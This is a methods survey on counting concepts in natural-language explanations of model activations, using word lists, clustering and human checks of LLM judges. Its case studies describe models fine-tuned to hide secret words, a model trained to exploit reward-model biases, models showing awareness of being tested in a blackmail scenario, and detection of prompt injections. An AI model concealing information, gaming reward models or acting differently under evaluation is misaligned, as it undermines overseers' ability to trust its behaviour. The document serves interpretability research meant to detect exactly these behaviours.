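Design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference require a known, nonzero probability of selecting each explanation for hand-coding, rather than a simple random sample. A researcher who picks "interesting" explanations to check cannot supply those probabilities. The standard forms of these methods also treat items as independent, so explanations from the same transcript need a bootstrap by transcript or a comparable adjustment. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. A team violates that assumption if it keeps hand-coding until it gets the estimate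 it expected.

All the correction methods treat the human labels as correct. If people wrongly accepted 1% of non-members and caught every member, they would report 4% where the codebook's rule gives 3%, and every method would reproduce the 4%. Dobi and colleagues found measurable noise in human labels. The majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines the share of members caught with the share of marks that are right. The labelling procedure can also add bias. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which draws them towards agreeing with it and makes the judge's error rates look lower than they are.

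*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to human coders who disagree. An adjudicator reviews a second random sample, also drawn with known probabilities, and a correction of the same form is applied to the coders' labels before those labels are used to correct the judge's. The method then assumes that the adjudicator is correct instead of the ordinary coders, and the adjudicator has far fewer explanations to read.

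## Case studies that count words in explanations

The simplest coder is a word list. Searching millions of explanations with one takes very little compute, and the same list always gives the same count on the same explanations. But a match depends only on vocabulary, so the error rates depend on the verbalizer's phrasing.

### How keyword matching works

Suppose a team wants to count the category "takes the situation for a test". It starts from the codebook and lists words that would signal the category, such as "test", "evaluation" and "benchmark". It then has to decide what counts as a match. Most programs ignore upper and lower case. The team also needs a rule for punctuation, because the hyphen can keep a program from matching "SWE-bench" with "swebench", even though a reader would see the same name.

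A plain search for "test" also finds "latest" and "contest". Requiring a word boundary on both sides removes these false matches. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ignore case and match a single word only when it appears as a whole word, so "dance" does not match "dancer". They match a phrase of several words wherever its characters appear.

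A whole-word search for "test" misses "tests" and "testing". Stemming solves this by reducing words to a common stem before the search, but it also merges words that researchers may need to distinguish. In one experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations into analogies such as "king − man + woman" and counted how often the explanation contained the expected answer. It did so 80% to 87% of the time when they used the activations at the words themselves. Some of the analogies involve the past tense. For these, a stemmer would reduce "walking" and "walked" to the same stem, so the search could count a word from the question as the answer.

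Negation is harder to handle because "no sign of a test" contains the word "test" but means the opposite of what the team is counting. A common rule discards a match when "no", "not" or "without" appears within the few words before it, though this also wrongly discards "not only a test but a trap". Quotations can also produce false matches. NLA explanations often quote the text under study, or a garbled version of it, so the word "test" inside quotation marks may mean only that a user mentioned a test.

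A word list can also miss explanations that use synonyms. In the blackmail scenario described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one explanation reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which contains none of the three words on the team's list. Adding "scenario" would catch it, but would also catch explanations about business planning and film plots. Each added word can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, and for a rare category the loss of specificity usually distorts the count more.

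Longer explanations are also more likely to contain a given word by chance. The Claude NLAs produce about 500 tokens per activation, while Torrielli and colleagues report an average of 130 for the NLAs of four open models. If a word turned up by chance once in every 1,000 tokens, 39% of the longer explanations would contain it, but only 12% of the shorter ones. Reporting matches per 1,000 tokens corrects for this, but if the verbalizer mentions a concept once per explanation regardless of length, the concept will look almost four times as common in the shorter explanations. Generating several explanations per activation also raises the chance that at least one contains a match. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore report both the share of single explanations with a match and the share of activations with a match in at least one of four explanations.

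Finally, the team freezes the word list and tests it on explanations that weren't used to write it. People code random samples of both the matched and the unmatched explanations, and the team can then correct for the list's errors in the same way as for an LLM judge's.

Even a carefully tested list is only one of many that could have been used. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write a list of words and phrases that suggest concealment, including "hint", "secret" and "I cannot say". They warn that the results depend on exactly what the list contains, a problem that a search for one known word does not have.

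### Twelve excerpts about being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print twelve excerpts to show what their LLM judge accepted as awareness of an evaluation and what it rejected. There is one of each for six evaluations, shortened here to a few telling words:

| Evaluation | Judged aware | Judged not aware |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | "a safety evaluation context" | "reasoning through tool availability" |
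| Destructive coding | "a coding assistant evaluation task" | "2025 Claude tooling" |
| Factual honesty | "LLM evaluation/benchmark context" | "careful evaluation of multiple sources" |
| SWE-bench | "swebench task format" | "analyzing Django/sentry code" |
| GPQA | "a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format" |
| MMMLU | "MMLU-style question conventions" | "Nigerian exam answer in progress" |

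A list consisting of "evaluation" and "benchmark" catches the first three aware excerpts and misses the other three, which refer to a benchmark by name. It also marks "careful evaluation of multiple sources", where the word describes the assistant's work. Small changes to the list alter the result a good deal:

| Word list | Aware excerpts caught | Other excerpts wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| "evaluation", "benchmark" | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
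| The same, plus "exam" | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| "evaluation", "benchmark", "swebench", "GPQA", "MMLU" | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The same five, ignoring "evaluation of" | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Adding "exam", a seemingly reasonable synonym, makes the list mark as many excerpts in one column as in the other, so it no longer separates the two. The benchmark names match only in the spelling the verbalizer happened to use. A team that copied the official names "SWE-bench" and "MMMLU" and required whole-word matches would miss both excerpts.

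The perfect score in the last row is no evidence that the list works, because every change was made after looking at the answers. The researchers also picked the excerpts as illustrations, half of them positive, so they are not a representative sample of what the NLA writes. Even on six randomly drawn, unseen positives, a list with a true sensitivity of 61% would catch all six about one time in twenty. Six negatives are even weaker evidence about specificity. A list that wrongly marked 3% of non-members, enough to ruin the count of a rare category, would still get all six right 83% of the time.

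### Earlier counts of neurons and brain regions

Researchers met the problem of sorting free text before verbalizers existed. Older tools for labelling neurons in image models chose each label from a fixed inventory of objects, materials and colours, so counting a category meant adding up identical labels. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the inventory with open-ended descriptions. Their tool, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, marks the regions responsible (together called *E*), and looks for the description *d* with the highest value of:

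log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

The first term favours descriptions that a person would probably give of those regions. The second penalises descriptions that people use for many neurons, with a weight λ of 0.2. Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to audit image models. They compared models trained on ordinary photographs with models trained on photographs with blurred faces, and found neurons sensitive to human faces even in the models trained on blurred faces.

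Any count of face neurons from such descriptions has to separate human faces from others. One neuron in the paper responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description leaves out the cupcakes. A search for "face" would group this neuron with neurons for human faces. The weight λ can also change the count even when the neurons stay the same, because a higher value shifts MILAN's descriptions towards rarer, more specific terms.

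Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used a statistical model to make the word lists in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. They generated short explanations for components of BERT, an early language model, and for 1,500 small regions of the human brain, using scans of three people who had listened to stories from podcasts. They dropped explanations that scored poorly in a test on synthetic text and fitted a topic model to the rest. A topic model reduces each explanation to its word counts and learns groups of words that tend to occur together. They used ten topics and assigned each explanation to the topic with the largest weight.

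Singh and colleagues report that social concepts, such as relationships and family, were much more common in the brain explanations than in those for BERT. But the topic behind this result also contains "action", "movement" and "physical", so an explanation about bodily movement could add to the "social" count. The difference in counts may also partly reflect the source texts, because the BERT components came from an analysis of Wikipedia articles, while the brain data came from people listening to stories, which are more likely to be about families.

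### Names of languages

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five such transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the explanations along each transcript for the names of languages. The name of the eventual reply's language appeared persistently, starting well before the model wrote anything in that language. Counts for other foreign languages stayed near zero.

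The other languages serve as a control, because all the names would have appeared if the verbalizer tended to mention foreign languages in general. The control does not show why a language was mentioned, since "Russian" matches an explanation about Russian food as well as one about a Russian-speaking user. In one transcript the prompt mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples support the explanations far more strongly than a word count from five selected transcripts could.

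The published curves are smoothed over windows of 5% of the transcript. If those windows are centred on each token, a curve starts to rise before the first match, so smoothing alone could produce a lead of a few per cent of the transcript.

### Counts over a verbalizer's training

Some studies keep the model under study fixed and count words while the verbalizer trains. Only the verbalizer changes, so any change in the counts comes from it.

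Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted terms in explanations of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. This model had learned in training to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers took nine prompts, generated explanations at the token that opens the assistant's reply, and searched them for terms related to reward models. The terms became more frequent as the NLA trained, but with a spike around the midpoint. The researchers say they do not understand the spike, but suggest that it may be noise in the string matching or a sign that an NLA's ability to express a single concept does not improve steadily.

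With nine prompts and one position in each, a phrase the verbalizer briefly favoured could produce such a spike. Reading the matched explanations from the midpoint would show whether they were about the model's hidden aim or merely used the vocabulary. A low count is just as hard to interpret. NLAs trained on a later layer did not produce the reward-model terms, but they often mentioned biases the model had learned, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The list would match almost nothing in these explanations, although they contain information about the same training.

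Researchers training an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B had Claude work a love of Carthage into all the warm-start summaries, to see whether the sentiment would survive later training. A count of the word "Carthage" is easier to interpret because almost no text would mention it otherwise. The word appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 training steps, in 0.6% after 200, and in 2 of 1,000 at the end of training, after 780 steps. Neither of those two expressed affection for the city, and one was about Carthage College.

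The final word count was therefore 0.2% when the true share of summaries expressing the sentiment was zero. If chance mentions were equally common after 200 steps, they made up a third of the 0.6% measured at that point. This hardly matters for the conclusion, since a few chance mentions can't explain a fall from 100% of summaries to 9%. It would matter to a team testing whether a trace of the sentiment remained.

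Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They gave the NLA the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and the original, and during extra training they gave the verbalizer a bonus reward whenever its explanation contained the right word. For seven Qwen models not used in this training, the share of explanations naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Using more concrete nouns could also produce such a rise, so the researchers counted how often each model's explanations named the other models' words. That rate stayed mostly below 2%.

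On the same Qwen models, the match rate for the list of concealment terms fell by an average of 9 percentage points. A team using only this list might have concluded that the models were concealing less. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the reward shifted the explanations from describing the concealment to naming the word. They had already seen that token positions good for naming the word were usually poor for describing the concealment, perhaps because a short explanation has little room for a second theme.

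### Template words

Word counts also reflect the verbalizer's style. In 40,000 explanations from the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, half from chats and half from other text, the word "Structured" opened about 80% of the chat explanations and 7% of the others. A team that used "structured" as a sign of orderly thinking would find it eleven times as common in chats. The person who generated the explanations read some of them, and almost all of those followed one format: a sentence on the type of document, a sentence quoting the context, and a sentence on the current token.

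He traced this format to the warm-start prompt, under which Claude must write a short series of features, the last describing the end of the text. The version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print for the Claude NLAs also encourages words such as "often" and "typically" where a model would be uncertain. Counting these words to measure a model's uncertainty would therefore partly measure how well the verbalizer had learned Claude's style. Later training removed Carthage, which did not help the reconstructor, but it does not remove the summaries' general style.

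Template words can mislead an LLM judge too. Blasi Núñez and colleagues asked an LLM agent to work out from NLA explanations what models had been fine-tuned on. For one model, which had learned to give risky financial advice, nearly every explanation opened with a label for genre and format, but only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent mistook the labels for the main finding.

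One way to detect such habits is to count the listed words in explanations where the concept should be absent. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted each secret word in the explanations of all the other models, "book" turned up everywhere, and "song" did so to a lesser extent. The high counts for the models that did conceal "book" and "song" were therefore poor evidence that the NLA had found the secret. But the control explanations must come from the same type of text. "Structured" has a background rate of 7% on web pages, so using them as the control for chats, where the rate is 80%, would make most of that 80% look like a finding.

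### Secret words and hidden instructions

Torrielli and colleagues provide the strongest case for counting words. They fine-tuned four open models to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it, making one version of each model per word, twelve in all. The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, but the right word still appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions, and one of the two wrong words at no more than 1.9%. The verbalizer could hardly have copied the right word from the text, because that word appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts. At positions where the text was identical for all three words, the right one still appeared in the explanations 12% to 25% of the time.

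In this experiment, containing the secret word is nearly equivalent to belonging to the category. The LLM judge accepted 98% of the explanations that contained the word, and 88% to 93% of the explanations it accepted contained the word. The researchers also knew from the fine-tuning which word each model was hiding, so they could check that the explanations were right as well as correctly coded.

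The same paper contains a count where a narrow set of phrases fails. Torrielli and colleagues looked for explanations that openly name a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. They counted phrases such as "prompt injection" and "hidden instruction", as well as descriptions of an instruction being overridden. The shares of all token positions were:

| Model | Secret word named | Accepted by judge (secret word) | Attack named | Accepted by judge (attack) |
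|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0.04% | 25.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 27.6% | 0.17% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 30.0% | 0.005% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 16.2% | 0.11% | 12.9% |

Explanations that named the attack were almost always right. For three of the models, at least 99% of them came from inside the attacker's text, and for Gemma-3-27B, four out of five did. But they made up less than 1% of the explanations the judge accepted. The judge's figures are somewhat too high because its question also fitted explanations of the legitimate instructions in the system message. Even so, it accepted 22% to 34% of the explanations from inside the attacker's text, so most of the gap comes from explanations that describe the attack in other words.

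Such low sensitivity also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Gemma-3-12B has 36 times as many relevant explanations as Gemma-3-27B by the count of named attacks, but slightly fewer by the judge's count. The first ratio probably reflects how often each verbalizer uses the phrase "prompt injection" more than how often it describes a prompt injection.

A word list works well for counting a distinctive name that the team knows in advance, such as a secret word or a language, provided that a control measures how often the name appears by chance. The count doesn't depend on an LLM judge that may become unavailable, so anyone with the explanations and the matching rules can reproduce it exactly. For a category like suspicion of being tested, which a verbalizer can express in many ways, a list is more useful for finding clear examples than for estimating how common the category is.

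## Exploratory studies that let clustering propose the categories

A word list can count only the concepts a team thought of in advance. With clustering, a program groups explanations by similarity, and the team then looks at what each group has in common. This helps the team find out what a new verbalizer mostly writes about. The share of explanations in each group is harder to interpret, because it also depends on several settings unrelated to the model under study.

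### From explanations to clusters

Most clustering methods put each text into exactly one group, so the team first has an LLM split the explanations into single claims.

An embedding model then converts each claim into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This conversion loses some distinctions. *TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) gives the example of two hotel reviews, one praising the breakfast buffet and the other the wine at dinner, that end up together under "Food". The claims "the task has the layout of a benchmark" and "the situation looks staged" could end up together in the same way, even though a codebook for suspicion of a test would include only the second.

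Many teams next reduce each embedding to between two and ten numbers, which makes clustering faster and often gives clearer clusters. How many numbers they keep can change the clusters considerably. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, clustered a small literary corpus with four known classes and scored how well the clusters matched the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one embedding model, the score on the English texts was 0.47 with two dimensions and 0.70 with ten.

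The most common clustering method is k-means, for which the team chooses the number of clusters *k*. It looks for the clusters *C*₁ to *C*ₖ that minimise the total squared distance between each embedding *x* and the mean *μ* of its cluster:

*W* = Σⱼ Σ_{*i* in *C*ⱼ} ‖*xᵢ* − *μⱼ*‖²

The program starts from *k* random centres, assigns every claim to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its claims, and repeats until nothing changes. A different random start can lead to a different result. The program assigns every claim to a cluster, however poorly it fits, so unusual claims inflate the nearest cluster.

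Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN group claims where many lie close together and leave the claims between those regions unassigned. The team doesn't set the number of clusters, but it does set a minimum cluster size, which strongly affects that number. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied HDBSCAN to about 271,000 Reddit texts and requested between 10 and 15 topics, but five of the six runs gave the same result, with six clusters. The minimum size was 541 texts, so a concept found in less than 0.2% of the texts could not form its own cluster.

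Hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step, compares every pair of items, so it quickly becomes impractical as the number of items grows. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on activations in which it used 229 GB of memory for 200,000 items, while k-means used 17.5 GB for 500,000. The 4.7 million explanations that Torrielli and colleagues generated would form about 11 trillion pairs.

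Finally, an LLM reads a sample of claims from each cluster and proposes a name. The team decides what to do with any unassigned claims, and the program counts the members of each cluster.

### How the number of clusters changes the ranking

The following example is constructed. Suppose a team has 100 claims, and their embeddings have only one dimension. 30 claims about a benchmark-like format lie at position 0, 25 claims that the situation looks staged lie at position 2, and 45 claims about debugging lie at position 10. K-means gives these results:

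| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | "Testing and evaluation", 55% | "Debugging", 45% |
| Second | "Debugging", 45% | "Benchmark format", 30% |
| Third | | "Staged situation", 25% |
| Total squared distance *W* | 54.5 | 0 |

At *k* = 2 the team would report that the explanations are mostly about testing, and at *k* = 3 that they are mostly about debugging. The result changes, even though the claims are the same, because the broad testing cluster splits while the debugging cluster stays whole. The team can't choose *k* by minimizing *W*, because the minimum never rises as *k* increases and reaches zero at the latest when every claim has its own cluster. Researchers often look for an "elbow", the point after which adding clusters reduces *W* only slowly.

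K-means is also poor at finding rare concepts. Splitting a cluster into two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ whose centres lie a distance *d* apart lowers *W* by:

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *d*²

Suppose only 3 claims describe a staged situation and 300 describe benchmark format, with the same distance of 2 between the centres of the two groups. Separating the 3 claims lowers *W* by 11.9. Splitting 400 debugging claims into two halves whose centres are only 0.5 apart lowers it by 25. Given one more cluster, k-means would therefore split the debugging claims and leave the 3 claims in "benchmark format", so the suspicion of a test would not appear as a separate category.

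One safeguard is to repeat the analysis at several values of *k* and report only what holds throughout. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) did this in a study of employment trends, using seven values from 2 to 10 and a new chance baseline for each. Text-based groups separated the trends better than chance at every value, but the ranking of the best text methods kept changing. A claim that one concept is the most common is also a ranking, so it needs the same check.

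### A taxonomy of reasoning steps

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thoroughly tested set of categories found by clustering. The researchers wanted to know what kinds of steps nine reasoning models take when they write out their reasoning. For each model, they collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on 12,102 exam questions. They represented each sentence by the average of the model's activations on it, so the clusters reflect what was happening inside the model as well as the wording.

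Instead of k-means, they trained a very small sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 5 to 50 features, at most three of which could be active for a sentence. Each feature served as a category. An LLM read the 100 sentences that activated a feature most strongly and 100 random ones from the same cluster, then wrote a title and a description of what the category includes and excludes.

Venhoff and colleagues scored the categories with three tests, all using LLM judges:

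- For consistency, a judge saw a category's description and had to tell its sentences from others.
- For completeness, a judge rated from 0 to 10 how well sentences fitted the category they had been given.
- For independence, a judge rated the similarity of every pair of categories, and the score was the fraction of pairs that it considered distinct.

The average of the three scores rose with the number of categories and began to level off at around 10 to 20. The researchers chose between 5 and 15 categories for each model.

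Fifteen categories form 105 pairs, so two nearly identical categories lower the independence score by less than one percentage point. They can still change a ranking by frequency. In a later experiment, the researchers steered a base model towards particular reasoning steps and reported how often they used each category. For one pair of 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, the top three were "Stepwise Analysis" (29%), "Performing Calculation Steps" (25%) and "Calculation Steps" (15%). Combined, the two calculation categories would come first, at 40%.

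Agreement between people and the judges was also measured, and on the three tests it was 0.45 to 0.52, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For well-defined categories, it reached 0.80 on the yes-or-no task and 0.92 on the ratings, so the judges can do these tasks when a category is clear. But the lower figures are the relevant ones for shares counted over the whole taxonomy, because it includes the ambiguous categories.

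To test the names, one person read the example sentences for the 15 categories of one model and wrote titles without seeing the LLM's. Eight matched exactly, six matched in part and one did not match. The person tended to name the subject matter, such as "Calculate physical properties", while the LLM tended to name the type of reasoning, such as "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider this strong validation, since 14 of 15 matched at least partly. It is less reassuring for a count, because the same share could be reported as how much physics the model does or how often it uses formulas, depending on who named the cluster.

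### Several concepts in one neuron or feature

Labels for neurons and features raise a different problem, because many of these components respond to several unrelated kinds of text. If each component gets only one label, the other kinds are left out of the count. Suppose 30 of 100 neurons respond to legal text, but law is the main subject for only 10 of them. Counting one label per neuron would give 10%, when the true share is 30%.

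Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, used clustering to find additional concepts that a model component responds to. For each component, they collected 1,000 text excerpts that activated it strongly, embedded them and divided them into five clusters with k-means. An LLM then described each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL was on an earlier list of neurons that might respond to a single concept, but it responded to quantities and indefinite articles, among other things.

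The PRISM study tested descriptions by generating matching texts and checking whether these activated the component more than random texts did. Guessing would score 0.5. For the neurons of GPT-2 XL, single labels from an earlier method scored 0.64. The best of the five PRISM descriptions scored 0.85, but the average of the five was only 0.65. A count of concepts uses all five descriptions, so the average is more relevant. For sparse autoencoder features in one Gemma model, the average was 0.43, which suggests that many of the extra labels were wrong.

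Because every component gets five descriptions, a component with one concept gets five versions of the same label, and one with eight concepts loses at least three. Kopf and colleagues measured how similar the five descriptions are, which can reveal the repeated labels. They also clustered all the descriptions into 50 groups, such as "Legal and Administrative Affairs". In a count based on such groups, each component should add at most one to a group, however many of its descriptions belong there. A component can still count in several groups, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

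*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of concepts per neuron vary. An LLM writes a broad explanation of a neuron and splits it into single conditions, which a clustering program groups. The average was 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. If these figures are right, counting one label per neuron captures only about a fifth of the concepts in the Llama model and less than half in the other two.

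However, the figures depend on how finely the LLM splits its explanations, and the main experiment does not test this. Liu and colleagues compared their method with a version that skipped the last step, in which the LLM refines each explanation. Refinement improved the predictions of neuron activity, but both versions used the same clusters, so the result does not show whether five concepts is a better number than three.

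### Whether the same clusters come back

A cluster's share means little if the cluster disappears when the team runs the program again. The usual measure of stability is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It takes every pair of texts and asks whether two clusterings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. If *R* is the fraction of pairs on which they agree and *E* is the fraction expected by chance for clusters of those sizes:

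ARI = (*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Egger reports that standard tools often reach only about 0.72 between runs that differ only in their random seed. He gives no table for this figure, and his paper promotes his own tool. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) clustered GPT-2's vocabulary five times with k-means and found that the ARI between runs fell as the number of clusters rose.

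Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, found more stability. They clustered 30,000 biographies of Twitter users and repeated the analysis with 100 random seeds, 100 samples of 80% of the texts and 100 samples of 80% of the embedding dimensions. Adjusted mutual information, a similar measure on the same scale, was generally above 0.7. The study used one dataset, one embedding model and one clustering method.

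An overall score can hide the loss of a small cluster. If a category contains 3% of the claims, pairs within it make up less than 0.1% of all pairs, so its claims can scatter across other clusters with little effect on the score. Miller and Alexander therefore also tracked individual clusters as the number of clusters, *k*, rose from 1 to 20, measuring how much of each came from a single cluster at the previous *k*. Only 8 of roughly 200 clusters drew less than half of their members from any one predecessor. Clusters whose names included "MAGA" or "Patriot" persisted from *k* = 6 to *k* = 11, while one that the LLM named "Soulful Truths Matter" broke up.

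Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of their autoencoders with five seeds and matched the 15 features between runs. On average, 93.3% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. But they also report that features within a single autoencoder often had similarities close to 1, so features for different categories could pass that threshold too. The test also compares only directions, so a matched category's share could still differ between runs.

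Changing the embedding model is a harder test than changing the seed. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranked embedding models by how well they matched people's own associations, and this ranking correlated at only 0.62 with the models' ranking on a standard benchmark. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee the groups people would make. But *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that a map of topics in free LLM output looked much the same with a different embedding model. Broad subjects such as religion or technology are probably less sensitive to the choice of embedding model than fine distinctions are.

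Categories can be stable across runs and still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) generated 50 artificial text collections with known topics and fitted a topic model to each one 50 times. The fitted topics generally matched each other across runs better than they matched the true topics.

### Clusters of style

Embeddings record both what a text is about and how it is written. Icard and colleagues tested this with Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus journey in many styles and Félix Fénéon's short news items, which cover many subjects in one style. GPT-4o rewrote each set in the style of the other, making four classes. Two of these classes tell the same bus story and differ only in style, so grouping by topic alone could not separate them. The best of 12 embedding models scored 0.85 on the French texts in two dimensions, and the worst scored 0.39. A high score means that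 style strongly influences the clusters, which is a disadvantage for counting concepts.

The source of a text can have the same effect. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) shows that summaries of bills in the US Congress and tweets by senators can form separate clusters even when they cover the same issues. If two verbalizers use different template phrases, their explanations could separate in the same way, and each verbalizer would appear to have its own concepts.

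The paper corrects for this by removing linear information that predicts the source from the embeddings, which improved clustering. This works for differences between verbalizers if both have explained comparable material. Removing the difference between test transcripts and ordinary ones would be a mistake, because it could also erase the suspicion of being tested that the team wants to count.

### Names and leftovers

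A short name makes a cluster look more uniform than it is. In PRISM, a cluster contains 200 excerpts on average, but the LLM receives only the 20 with the highest activations. The quality of the descriptions also depends on what information the LLM is given. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), LLM descriptions of publication clusters were among the weakest in a "Blind" setting and better in more structured ones.

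A team can check a cluster's name by drawing random claims from inside and outside the cluster and coding whether each one fits the name. This treats the cluster as another coder, with a sensitivity and a specificity. Suppose a cluster called "suspicion of a test" holds 12% of the claims, and the name fits 70% of its members and 2% of the claims outside it. The true share of claims that fit the name is then 0.70 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or 10.2%.

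Density-based methods can leave texts unassigned, so a concept's share depends on whether the denominator includes them. Egger tested BERTopic, a popular program that uses HDBSCAN, on four standard datasets. It left 18.8% of the texts unassigned on average, ranging from 8.6% for BBC News to 27.8% for AG News. A concept might make up 10% of all claims in each of two conditions, with all of its claims assigned. If 8.6% of claims were unassigned in one condition and 27.8% in the other, the concept would make up 10.9% of the assigned claims in the first and 13.9% in the second. Reporting shares of all claims, with "unassigned" as its own row, avoids this.

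Moving unassigned sentences into existing clusters also changes the counts. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, ran BERTopic 1,140 times, and the runs on his larger collection left between 41,846 and 62,180 sentences unassigned. He concludes that reducing this number mainly enlarges the biggest topics. The evidence is mixed, since the correlation between unassigned sentences and uneven topic sizes was positive in one collection and negative in the other.

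Texts that clustering leaves unassigned can also be the first examples of a new theme. *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025) followed news articles that began as outliers. All of them soon joined a topic with one embedding model, but with another the share in a topic peaked at 96% and later fell to 50%.

### Testing a difference on fresh data

After clustering, a team will usually look for the clusters that differ most between two conditions. Suppose there are 20 clusters, each with 5% of the claims, and 400 claims per condition. Even if the conditions are identical, there is about a 64% chance that at least one cluster shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, treating the 20 comparisons as independent. The largest gap will typically be about 3.3 percentage points, enough to make a concept look twice as common in one condition as in the other.

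Clusters can also form around a peculiarity of the sample. If one long test transcript about a discount function supplies 20 of the 400 test claims, those 20 may form a cluster that contains 5% of the test claims and none of the claims from ordinary use. Under a standard significance test that treats claims as independent, this difference would be highly significant, but a new sample of transcripts would probably contain no such cluster. The problem is less severe if the team fixed a single comparison in advance and uses a significance test that keeps the claims from each transcript together. In exploratory work, though, the team usually chooses the comparison after seeing the clusters.

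The solution is to use some transcripts to find the categories and others to count them:

1. Before clustering, the team randomly assigns whole transcripts to an exploration set or a counting set.
2. It clusters the exploration set at several values of *k* and with several seeds, merges near-duplicates and splits clusters that mix concepts.
3. It writes a codebook for the resulting categories, including "other", and decides which differences it will test. After this it changes nothing.
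4. It codes the counting set and reports shares of all claims, including "other".

For the last step, a program can assign each new claim to the nearest saved cluster centre. This takes little compute and is reproducible, but it preserves any grouping by style and forces new kinds of claims into old clusters unless the team sets a maximum distance. An LLM judge with the written codebook can ignore style and assign claims to "other", though it makes its own errors. With either method, the team can use a hand-coded random sample from the counting set to correct the shares.

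Splitting the transcripts evenly between the exploration set and the counting set increases the sampling error of the final count by about 41% compared with counting them all. If explanations are easy to generate, the team can collect more transcripts to make up for this. A large "other" category in the counting set is a sign that the categories drawn from the exploration set are incomplete.

Categories can also fit new material so unevenly that few of them remain useful. Venhoff and colleagues found their categories in answers to exam questions from many fields, then applied them to mathematics problems. For one 14-billion-parameter model, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for 99% of the positions where the researchers steered the base model on one set of problems. These positions are not a random sample of the model's reasoning, but a team that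 found a distribution this uneven in its counting set would need to return to exploration and then collect fresh transcripts for the new count.

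## Agreement studies: people and LLM judges coding the same items

Once a team has a codebook, an LLM judge usually applies it to thousands of explanations. An agreement study tests the judge by having people code some of the same items and comparing the labels. This can reveal coding errors, but not whether an explanation is true of the model, because the people and the judge read the same text.

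Researchers have run agreement studies on several kinds of text. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) scored models' explanations of their image classifications. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) coded the reasoning that models write before they answer. The other three studies coded text that doesn't explain a model: chatbot replies to users who had challenged an answer (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), messages from human tutors (*AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and social media posts, news and city council speech about homelessness (*Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025). None of the five studies used explanations of activations, so their exact figures may not hold for a verbalizer's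 output, but similar problems are likely.

### Building the judge

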